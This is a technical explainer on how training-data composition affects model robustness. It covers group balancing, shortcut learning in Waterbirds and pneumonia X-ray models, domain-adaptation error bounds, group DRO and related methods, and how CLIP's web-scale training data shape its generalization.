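A group's share can also matter because of what the model learns to associate with that group. Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and each bird appears against either water or land, which gives four groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* calculates the accuracy expected from each mix of such groups in a simplified setting. The bird's features and the background's features each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), centered on opposite points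 for the two kinds of bird or background. The paper finds the best linear classifier for a given training mix and tests it on equal numbers from all four groups.

With moderately distinct birds and backgrounds, an even mix gives an accuracy of 0.921. The best tenth of the 117,649 mixes in the calculation score above 0.918, so more than 11,000 mixes come within 0.3 percentage points of the even mix's accuracy. Many of them are far from even.

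Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, and 80% of each appear against water. The four groups then make up 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% of the data. The background gives no information about the bird, so the best classifier ignores it and reaches the same accuracy, 0.921, on every group. In this model, a mix makes accuracy uneven when it links the background to the bird, which unequal group sizes alone don't do.

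The calculation leaves out sampling error because it assumes the developer knows the training distribution exactly. But 10% of a small dataset may be too few images to learn from, the problem that Rolf and colleagues' formula describes. The main result still held for real neural networks. In experiments that trained models on 343 mixes of each of four image and text datasets, many unbalanced mixes were again among the best.

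The paper also gives a rule for collecting data. It describes the mix of training data by three numbers: the share of birds that are waterbirds, the share of waterbirds that are on water, and the share of landbirds that are on land. The rule estimates how much a small change in each number would raise accuracy, changes the mix in the direction that raises accuracy fastest, and repeats. This requires an estimate of how easily the model can tell waterbirds from landbirds and water from land.

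In tests that started from three unbalanced mixes, following the rule raised accuracy faster than moving straight toward an even split. The researchers chose these mixes because their theory predicted a large advantage there, so the usual gain is probably smaller. Developers can also use the rule to set the target mix when they repeat examples from small groups instead of collecting new ones. On an artificial version of the bird images, this raised worst-group accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 36.6% when the target was an even split.

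### When balancing works and when it fails

Balancing has generally worked well despite these exceptions. In 2022 Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing the data could compete with more complicated methods on worst-group accuracy. Weng and colleagues note that it was among the best remedies for performance gaps between the sexes on chest X-rays, although it did not remove them all.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the example of a model trained to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. About half of the women and 7% of the men had blond hair. The model's worst-group accuracy was 31.4% after training on the original data. Training on balanced data raised this to 67.4% and raised overall accuracy on a balanced test from 79.1% to 83.9%.

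Balancing in this study does not mean equal numbers of men and women. It means removing the link between the label and the group, for example by giving each example the weight

w = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z)

where y is the label and z is the group. If men and women were equally common in the photographs, each blond man would get a weight of about 4 and each blond woman about 0.6. An even split between men and women would have changed nothing, because the model could still have used a person's apparent sex to guess their hair color.

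Schrouff and colleagues also work out when this kind of balancing is enough. They divide the input into the part connected with the label but not the group (the animal in a wildlife photograph, say), the part connected only with the group (the background), and any part connected with both, such as fur whose color depends on the habitat. Balancing produces an accurate model that stays accurate when the link between label and group changes, provided that

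- among cases with the same label, the animal looks the same whatever the background, and
- among cases with the same background, the rest of the image has no connection with the label or the animal.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They usually hold when the label determines the input (as the kind of animal determines what is in a photograph) and the link between the label and the background is a coincidence. The researchers created such a case by adding a band of red or blue noise to images of handwritten digits, with a color that usually matched the label. On test images without this link, worst-group accuracy was 38.0% for a model trained on the original data and 83.6% for one trained on balanced data.

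Balancing can fail when the input determines the label, as when the text of a product review determines whether readers find it helpful. One study added artificial markers to common words in reviews and balanced the data so that the markers did not predict the rating. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 39.9%, but accuracy on data like each model's own training data fell from 65.8% to 57.4%.

Balancing can also fail when it leaves out a feature linked to the answer. When the researchers added a green cross to the digits that was also linked to the answer, but balanced only for the color of the noise, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. Worst-group accuracy was 0% when the color of the noise depended on both the answer and the group.

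These conditions are hard to check in practice because developers usually can't separate an image into these parts. In the celebrity photographs, a typical case, worst-group accuracy was still more than 16 points below overall accuracy after balancing. Further tests suggested another factor but did not identify it.

### When extra data make a model worse

Rolf and colleagues' formula implies that more data never hurts, since each of its terms either shrinks or stays the same as data are added. Rolf and colleagues also found a counterexample. Their collection of 16,965 skin images included 7,401 from a single study, all of them benign. Leaving that study out improved results on images from the other studies, raising the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the condition than to a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

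In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used records from 12 American hospitals to train models to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They started with 1,500 patients from each hospital, then added patients from other hospitals. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

Similarity between hospitals partly predicted how adding one hospital's data would change performance at another. Shen and colleagues measured similarity with a source classifier, as in adversarial validation. For hospital 199, the AUROC was 0.842 with its own data alone. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation between this measure and the change in performance was only −0.30.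 Differences in the mix of age, sex and race did not reliably predict the change.

The effect on the worst-served patients was even less predictable. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58.3% to 83.3% but lowered it at hospital 199 from 75.0% to 50.0%. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably caused the drop, so neither change is a good guide to what would happen at other hospitals.

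### Spending a collection budget

Someone with a fixed budget should first check that the labels and instruments are sound for every group, because extra examples can't lower a group's minimum error. They also have to decide whether they want the lowest average error, equal errors or the best result for the worst-served group. In the worked example, getting the lowest average error requires 27% of the training data to come from group B, and the other two aims require 80%.

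It is then worth spending part of the budget on a pilot sample with a reasonable number of examples from every group, and keeping some of them for testing. Training on different mixes of the same size shows which groups gain from a larger share. If a group's error doesn't fall as its share rises, the money is probably better spent on better labels or measurements for that group. For a pretrained model, checking latent separation first takes less work. But a result for broad groups may hide differences within them. Alloula and colleagues point out that the balance between White and non-White patients may not matter even where the balance among specific ethnic groups does. They also warn against using such results as an excuse not to collect data on marginalized groups.

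A pilot sample gives only a rough estimate of the best mix of groups. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and used it to choose the mix for a new training set. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than either a proportional or an even split, without raising the average error. But across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Buying data in batches and testing each group after every batch is therefore safer than committing the whole budget to one estimate.

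The developer should count how many examples in each group have each label. A few hundred pictures of blond men may help more than thousands of additional pictures of men in general. The developer should also test a small sample of data from a new hospital or website before buying a large quantity.

If a pilot isn't possible, a sensible default is for a group's share of the training data to fall between its share of the population and an even split, closer to even if the group is likely to be harder to learn. In the worked example, the average error stays within about 0.14 points of its minimum for any group B share from 10% to 50%.

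If the final sample still doesn't match the target population, reweighting can correct part of the difference. Asiaee and Aryan show that with limited data the best weight for a group is usually between its share of the training data and its share of the target population:

weight = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share

The value of γ, between 0 and 1, should be larger when the minority sample is small or when nearly the same model works for both groups. In the healthcare example, where the minority group makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the region, a γ of 0.25 gives that group a total weight of 25%. A developer can choose γ by trying several values and comparing the results on data held back from training.

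## Why models fail on inputs unlike their training data

Training rewards a model for using any feature that helps it match the labels in its training data. If nearly all the cows in that data stand on grass, a model can use grass to identify them, but it may then fail on a cow on a beach, a classic example that Groh repeats. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead applies the term to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions such as real-world use.

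A classifier can score highest on the training distribution by using a shortcut. The accuracy formula in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* gives the size of the gain in the previous section's example. A classifier that ignores the background is right 92% of the time on every group. Suppose 95% of the training birds appear against their usual background. The best linear classifier for those data gives the background a little over half as much weight as the bird, which raises overall accuracy to 96%. It is right on 97% of the birds in their usual setting but only about 71% of the others. If half of all birds were out of place, its overall accuracy would be 84%.

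### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They pasted cut-out photographs of birds onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so only 56 waterbirds are on land. In the test images, half of each kind of bird is on each background. A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of the training images, half of the test images and none of the waterbirds on land.

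The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way, by minimizing its average loss. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on the worst group. It had probably memorized the 56 exceptions without learning anything from them that applied to new images.

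The same pattern appeared in two less artificial datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a model trained to recognize blond hair had an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nobody" in the contradictions, so those words became a shortcut. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

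### A pneumonia model that could recognize the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found an unintended shortcut in medical images. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. The share of X-rays labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained models on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each model's AUROC.

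| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on its two parts. This is possible because AUROC measures how often a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. So in about 73% of comparisons, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and a model can get all of these right by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed that a rule using only each hospital's pneumonia rate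 scored 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital isn't a reliable solution either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

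To isolate the effect of the pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. When the rates were reversed, the scores were 0.849 and 0.683.

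This is good evidence that the shortcut inflated the scores at the training hospitals. The evidence that it made the model worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The model trained on both sources has the highest Indiana score in the table, so pooling the data may have helped the model while making the combined test score a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. The pneumonia rates depended partly on labeling, since the method used for Mount Sinai counted more of the uncertain cases as positive.

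Testing at another hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes, but it would miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

### A limit on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much error a model can make when it moves from a source (the training distribution) to a target (the population it will serve). For a model h that gives yes-or-no answers,

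ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the model's error rates on the target and the source. The term ½ d(S, T) measures the distance between the two input distributions as the largest difference between source and target in how often two models of the kind under consideration disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single model of that kind can achieve.

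The proof compares h with the model that achieves λ, which I will call h*.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound.

To apply the bound to Waterbirds, suppose there are only two models to choose from, one that recognizes every bird and one that recognizes every background. They disagree on 5% of the training images and 50% of the test images, so ½ d is 45 points. The bird model is always right, so λ is zero. The bound for the background model is 5 + 45 + 0 = 50%, which is exactly its error rate on the test images. The bound for the bird model is 45%, although that model makes no errors. Because the bound is a worst case for every model with a given source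 error, a developer can't use it to predict how a particular model will do.

Developers can estimate the distance from unlabeled data with adversarial validation, but λ depends on the true answers in the target, which they usually don't have. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example where the distance is small but λ is large. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every model answers yes below some cutoff and no above it. The source inputs are odd multiples of a tiny step, and the right answer is always no. The target inputs are even multiples, and the right answer is always yes. The two sets are interleaved, so the distance between them is very small, and no input has different answers in the two sets. Yet a model that is perfect on the source is wrong on almost the whole target, because λ is close to 1.

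The paper proves that this problem affects every algorithm that has no labeled target data. Even if the relationship between input and answer stays the same, neither a small distance between the source and target data nor the existence of one model that works on both is enough on its own to guarantee success. A small amount of labeled target data can help a lot. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyze training a model to minimize a weighted mix of source and target error. On real sentiment classification data, a suitable mix did better than source or target data alone.

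The bound also covers only the average error on the target. A model could be wrong for every member of a group that makes up 2% of the target population, and this would add only two percentage points to the average error. To bound the error for that group, a developer would have to treat the group itself as the target.

### Underspecification

A model can also fail in use because the training data did not distinguish it from a better one. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, a model that recognized birds and a model that recognized backgrounds would both be perfectly accurate on the training data and on any test drawn from the same distribution. Which one training produced would depend on details such as the network's random initial weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern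 Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This differs from the case in which the data favor a shortcut, because here a model that also worked in deployment would do just as well on the held-out data.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting points. The copies had nearly identical accuracy on the standard test (75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 points), but their accuracy varied much more on corrupted images. The researchers also built 1,000 models that predict a medical trait from people's genes, and these differed in how well they transferred to a new population. Models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to be more accurate on new data, but similar benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that two models are interchangeable.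 A developer who retrains a model on the same data should repeat the tests for each group and setting, because the new version may have different weaknesses.

### Training methods that protect small groups

**Importance weighting** multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, such as one divided by its group's share of the data. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land would get a weight of about 86. This often has little effect on a large neural network, because once the network fits every training example, each loss is close to zero even after weighting. Weighting works better with regularization, which is any constraint that keeps a model from fitting the training data perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* describes a further problem with weights chosen to match unlabeled target data. Two tasks can look the same in the available data, yet weighting greatly improves the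 result in one and greatly worsens it in the other.

**Resampling** draws examples from each group equally often. In 4,795 draws from Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would appear about 21 times. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because it emphasized the rarest group too much and the others too little.

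**Group distributionally robust optimization**, or group DRO, minimizes the largest group loss instead of the average:

minimize over models: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step, it increases the weight of a group with a high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to them. The weights therefore change with the model's losses during training, whereas resampling fixes them in advance. Sagawa and colleagues report that this increases running time by less than 5%.

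Group DRO also fails when the network can fit all its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. On CelebA, it had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. Strong regularization changes this by forcing the network to get some training examples wrong. With strong regularization on Waterbirds, switching from ordinary training to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 97.5% on the training data and from 21.3% to 84.6% on the test data. Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a setting to tune. This raised worst-group test accuracy to 90.5%.

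Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though the labels can be imperfect. When lipstick-wearing replaced sex as a label in CelebA and four irrelevant traits were added, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels. Group DRO can also lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, with each method tuned, its average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary training. If new cases have the same mix of groups as the training data, ordinary training makes fewer errors overall.

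**Last-layer retraining** relies on the finding that an ordinary network often represents the bird well even when its final answer depends on the background. The developer freezes the rest of the network and refits only the last layer, using held-out data that include enough of the rare group and give the groups equal weight. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) refitted the last layer of the same Waterbirds networks in *ProME*, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% with held-out images but 73.8% with the training images, which include only 56 waterbirds on land. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference was less than two percentage points.

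Invariance methods divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals, to find features whose link with the label is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes a classifier if scaling its output up or down would reduce the loss in any environment, because the classifier is then not the best one for that environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalizes differences in loss between environments. In a published test on colored digits, where the link between color and label reverses between training and testing, IRM was 66.9% accurate and ordinary training was 17.1% accurate.

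These methods need environments in which the shortcut varies. If every hospital in the data treats collapsed lungs with chest tubes, the tube will look like a stable sign of the disease, and neither penalty will discourage a model from using it.

### Results on shared benchmarks

The tests above use groups that the researchers knew about and that appeared in the training data. Results are less encouraging when a model is used in a new setting. Koh and colleagues found in WILDS that models still performed worse under real-world shifts when trained with existing methods designed to prevent the drop. DomainBed, a 2020 benchmark by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared methods for unfamiliar domains on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them.

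More recent work focuses on known kinds of groups but tries to reduce the need for group labels. Wang and colleagues compiled the worst-group accuracies below, in percent. The CivilComments dataset consists of online comments that a model has to label as toxic or not, grouped by the identities they mention.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
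| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| Resampling | Training and tuning | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | Refitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | Refitting and tuning | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |

JTT trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. XRM infers the groups and passes them to group DRO. Its results are close to or better than those of group DRO with real group labels, which suggests that a developer may not need to label the whole training set. Someone still has to label a test set, because measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing the groups.

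ProME first trains the network briefly in the ordinary way. It then scores each example by how much more closely the network's representation of it resembles the average for its own class than that for the other class. Examples that conflict with a shortcut tend to score low, so the method splits the data at the median score and treats the halves as two environments. It continues training with the IRM and REx penalties and saves several versions of the network. Finally, it refits the last layer of each version on balanced validation data and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data.

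The figures for the other methods come from their original papers, which used different procedures, so small differences in the table mean little. Ordinary training on Waterbirds scores 74.9% here, but Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% and 63.7% with different settings. ProME's experiments suggest that its new way of finding environments contributes little on Waterbirds. Four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before the last layer was refitted and by only 1.25 points afterward. The final result was 90.7% without the invariance penalty and 90.3% with it. Refitting the last layer alone doesn't explain the 78.7% on CivilComments, since ordinary last-layer retraining reached only 70.1% there. Explaining that gap would require a comparison under identical conditions.

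### Better algorithms or better data

Researchers disagree about whether to improve robustness by changing the training method or the data. The best evidence for changing the method comes from the Waterbirds benchmark. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than 25 points without adding to the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. A hospital that can't get more records of a rare group could also benefit from changing the training method.

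But the validation data also contributed to this experiment's results. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings on a validation set in which half of the waterbirds were on land, and they acknowledge that tuning would be harder and less reliable with a validation set as unbalanced as the training data. That validation set has about 1,200 images, which must include well over 100 waterbirds on land, about twice as many as the training set has. Last-layer retraining and ProME learn from those images directly, so part of their advantage over ordinary training comes from training on more of the hard cases.

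Groh argues that developers should directly address the process that produces the data. The impossibility results support part of this argument because, without further assumptions, no algorithm can make up for missing information about the target. Models trained on very large web collections also tend to be more robust to some shifts, which is hard to attribute to a special training objective. But more data of the same kind would not have helped the pneumonia model if the hospitals' pneumonia rates had stayed so different.

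Data probably matter more overall, because the best methods rely on someone having identified the shortcut and collected examples that contradict it. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* treats the two approaches as complementary, and also applies its rule for choosing a data mix to last-layer retraining. A developer with an existing model could sensibly start by buying a few hundred labeled cases from where the model is used, including combinations that are rare in training. The developer can use some of them to test whether the model has a problem and, if it does, use the rest to refit the last layer before paying for a new training set.

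## What large web-trained models cover and where they fall short

The remedies described so far require knowing which cases are missing. Another approach is to train on so much data that few cases are missing. The best-studied example is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and training makes each image's list similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labeled examples of the new task. The original CLIP is far behind current models, but some models of the same design have public training data, so researchers can check what that data contains.

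### Why CLIP was more robust than earlier models

Models trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories, typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in much the same way. CLIP lost about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible reasons for the difference: the size of the training set, the mix of images in it, the use of captions in training, the phrases used in testing, and the training objective.

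More accurate models usually do better on shifted tests too, so the researchers used a measure that removes this effect:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected there from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy

Earlier experiments had already ruled out size. Training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

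To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained one model on the photos with this text and another on the same photos with ordinary category labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP. The researchers then took about 15 million captioned Flickr images, on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness, and trained a model on the images alone. They next taught this model category names using the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one of those names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model that used all the captions.

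Neither changing the test phrases nor training on ImageNet with similar objectives explained the robustness, which left the mix of training images as the remaining explanation. The Flickr experiment directly supports this, since training on a different set of images made models more robust with or without captions. But it doesn't show which property of the images matters. A varied training set might teach a model features that work on many kinds of images, or it might contain images like those in the test.

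### Images that resemble the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation on LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. One of their test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet categories. LAION-400M had near-duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings, while ImageNet's training photos had near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings with a near-duplicate and 35% of those with nothing similar.

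The researchers then removed the 8.3 million training images, out of about 201 million, that were more similar to a test drawing than any ImageNet image was. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while the usual trend for ImageNet-trained models predicted about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But the training set still contained drawings of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's filtered images were drawings, paintings or other artistic depictions. The researchers built a classifier to separate these from photographs and used it to assemble a training set of 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained on this set averaged 22.0% on seven tests of drawings, paintings and similar images, while a model trained on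 a random LAION sample of the same size averaged 40.7%. The two did about equally well on photographs (36.9% and 37.6%). Replacing 13 million of the photographs in the first training set with artistic images raised the average on the artistic tests to 40.5%.

Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle drawings therefore came from having seen drawings, though not necessarily of the same objects. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much each kind of image helps. They trained CLIP models on photographs of every category plus different sets of other images, keeping the datasets similar in size, and then tested the models on sketches of some of the categories.

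| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as paintings and clip art | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other categories among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of things not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

Variety in the training data helps with a style the model has never seen, but it doesn't fully replace examples of the right objects in that style. The third row is slightly worse than the second, probably because the model learns a shortcut. If it has seen sketches of cats but not of dogs, it may learn that a sketch means "cat" and then misclassify sketches of dogs. The benefit also depends on the new style having something in common with the old ones. Variety hardly helped with very simple doodles.

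### Accuracy and the number of examples

If a model needs examples of each kind of thing, the next question is how many. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five public training sets. An example counted only if the concept was in both the caption and the image, according to an automatic image tagger. They compared the counts with the results of 34 models, including 24 that generate images from text. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

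accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points. The table gives average accuracy for two of the CLIP models.

| Training examples of the concept | Model trained on 3 million pairs | Model trained on 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 13.9% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 20.2% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 32.9% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 44.3% | 76.7% |

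A tenfold increase in a concept's examples adds about 10 points in the smaller set and 6 in the larger one. Performance on rare concepts is therefore hard to improve by collecting more of the same data, because going from 100 examples to 1,000 means making the whole dataset ten times larger. In every training set, more than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare, and they tended to be the same ones because all the sets came from the web. The counts are rough, and the method probably missed some examples, because the larger model was right 60.4% of the time on concepts with a count of zero.

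Common things might also just be easier to recognize. The trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it appeared again in a set of computer-generated images, but neither check rules out a difference in difficulty. Changing the frequencies provides better evidence. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that shows a model rare concepts more often during training. The model did better on those concepts than one that had seen twice as many samples, and it lost almost nothing on common concepts. Some frequent categories in the same experiments had low accuracy, so frequency is only part of the explanation.

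Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Among models trained on the same two billion pairs, the smallest scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on the rare concepts, a gap of 25 points. The largest scored 80.1% and 63.5%, a gap of 17 points. The best of the 40 models, trained on more carefully selected data, had a gap of 12 points. Larger models and better data selection both seem to narrow the gap. Rarity may not explain all of it, because a test full of similar snakes, birds and aircraft might be harder than ImageNet even if every category were common.

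The trend seems to hold for emotions as well as objects. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that models that take both images and text are worse at recognizing emotions with rarer names, such as contempt and helplessness. It measures rarity by how often the words appear in books, not in the models' training data, so the link to training frequency is indirect.

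### New combinations of familiar things

No dataset can contain every combination of objects, so models need to handle combinations they have not seen. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected test images and captions whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. CLIP models found the image that matched a caption about as well for these combinations as for familiar ones. The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies in the training data predicted success. For a pair with one million examples of one object and 100 of the other, this is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. Because the rarer object limits performance, the researchers recommend balancing how often objects appear.

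*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports less encouraging results, with large accuracy gaps between pairs of concepts that often appear together in training and pairs that rarely do, both in CLIP and in larger models built on it. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A model can often find the right image by recognizing only one of the objects in a caption, but that doesn't help it answer a question about the other object. A developer shouldn't assume that a model will recognize a familiar object in an unusual place just because it has seen many examples of each separately.

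### Household objects by country and income

The web contains far more images from some places than others, and more photos of rich homes than poor ones. Researchers often study the effect of this imbalance using Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photos of household items and activities from 63 countries that records each household's monthly income.

The largest public test of whether scale helps is by Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. At Google DeepMind, they trained relatives of CLIP on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion web images with text. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so those with less data saw each example more often. These are the error rates of the largest model:

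| Task | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet categories | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Naming landmarks | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Naming Dollar Street objects | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Identifying where a Dollar Street photo was taken | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra data help more with cultural diversity than with standard Western benchmarks. This is true on average, but most of the gain in the table is in identifying where a photo was taken. The model improved only slightly at naming the objects in a photo, which matters more to someone who wants an app to recognize their stove.

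They also report that scale reduces gaps between groups. On GeoDE, a set of common objects photographed in different regions, the gap between regions fell for all three model sizes, for example from 4.0 to 2.8 points. But the income gap on Dollar Street barely changed. With ten times as much data, it went from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the smallest model, from 29.8 to 30.4 in the middle one and from 33.0 to 32.1 in the largest. *STAMP* (2026) compared many image models on 1,600 Dollar Street photos. The models it ranked highest were more accurate for every income group, but their advantage was larger on higher-income homes.

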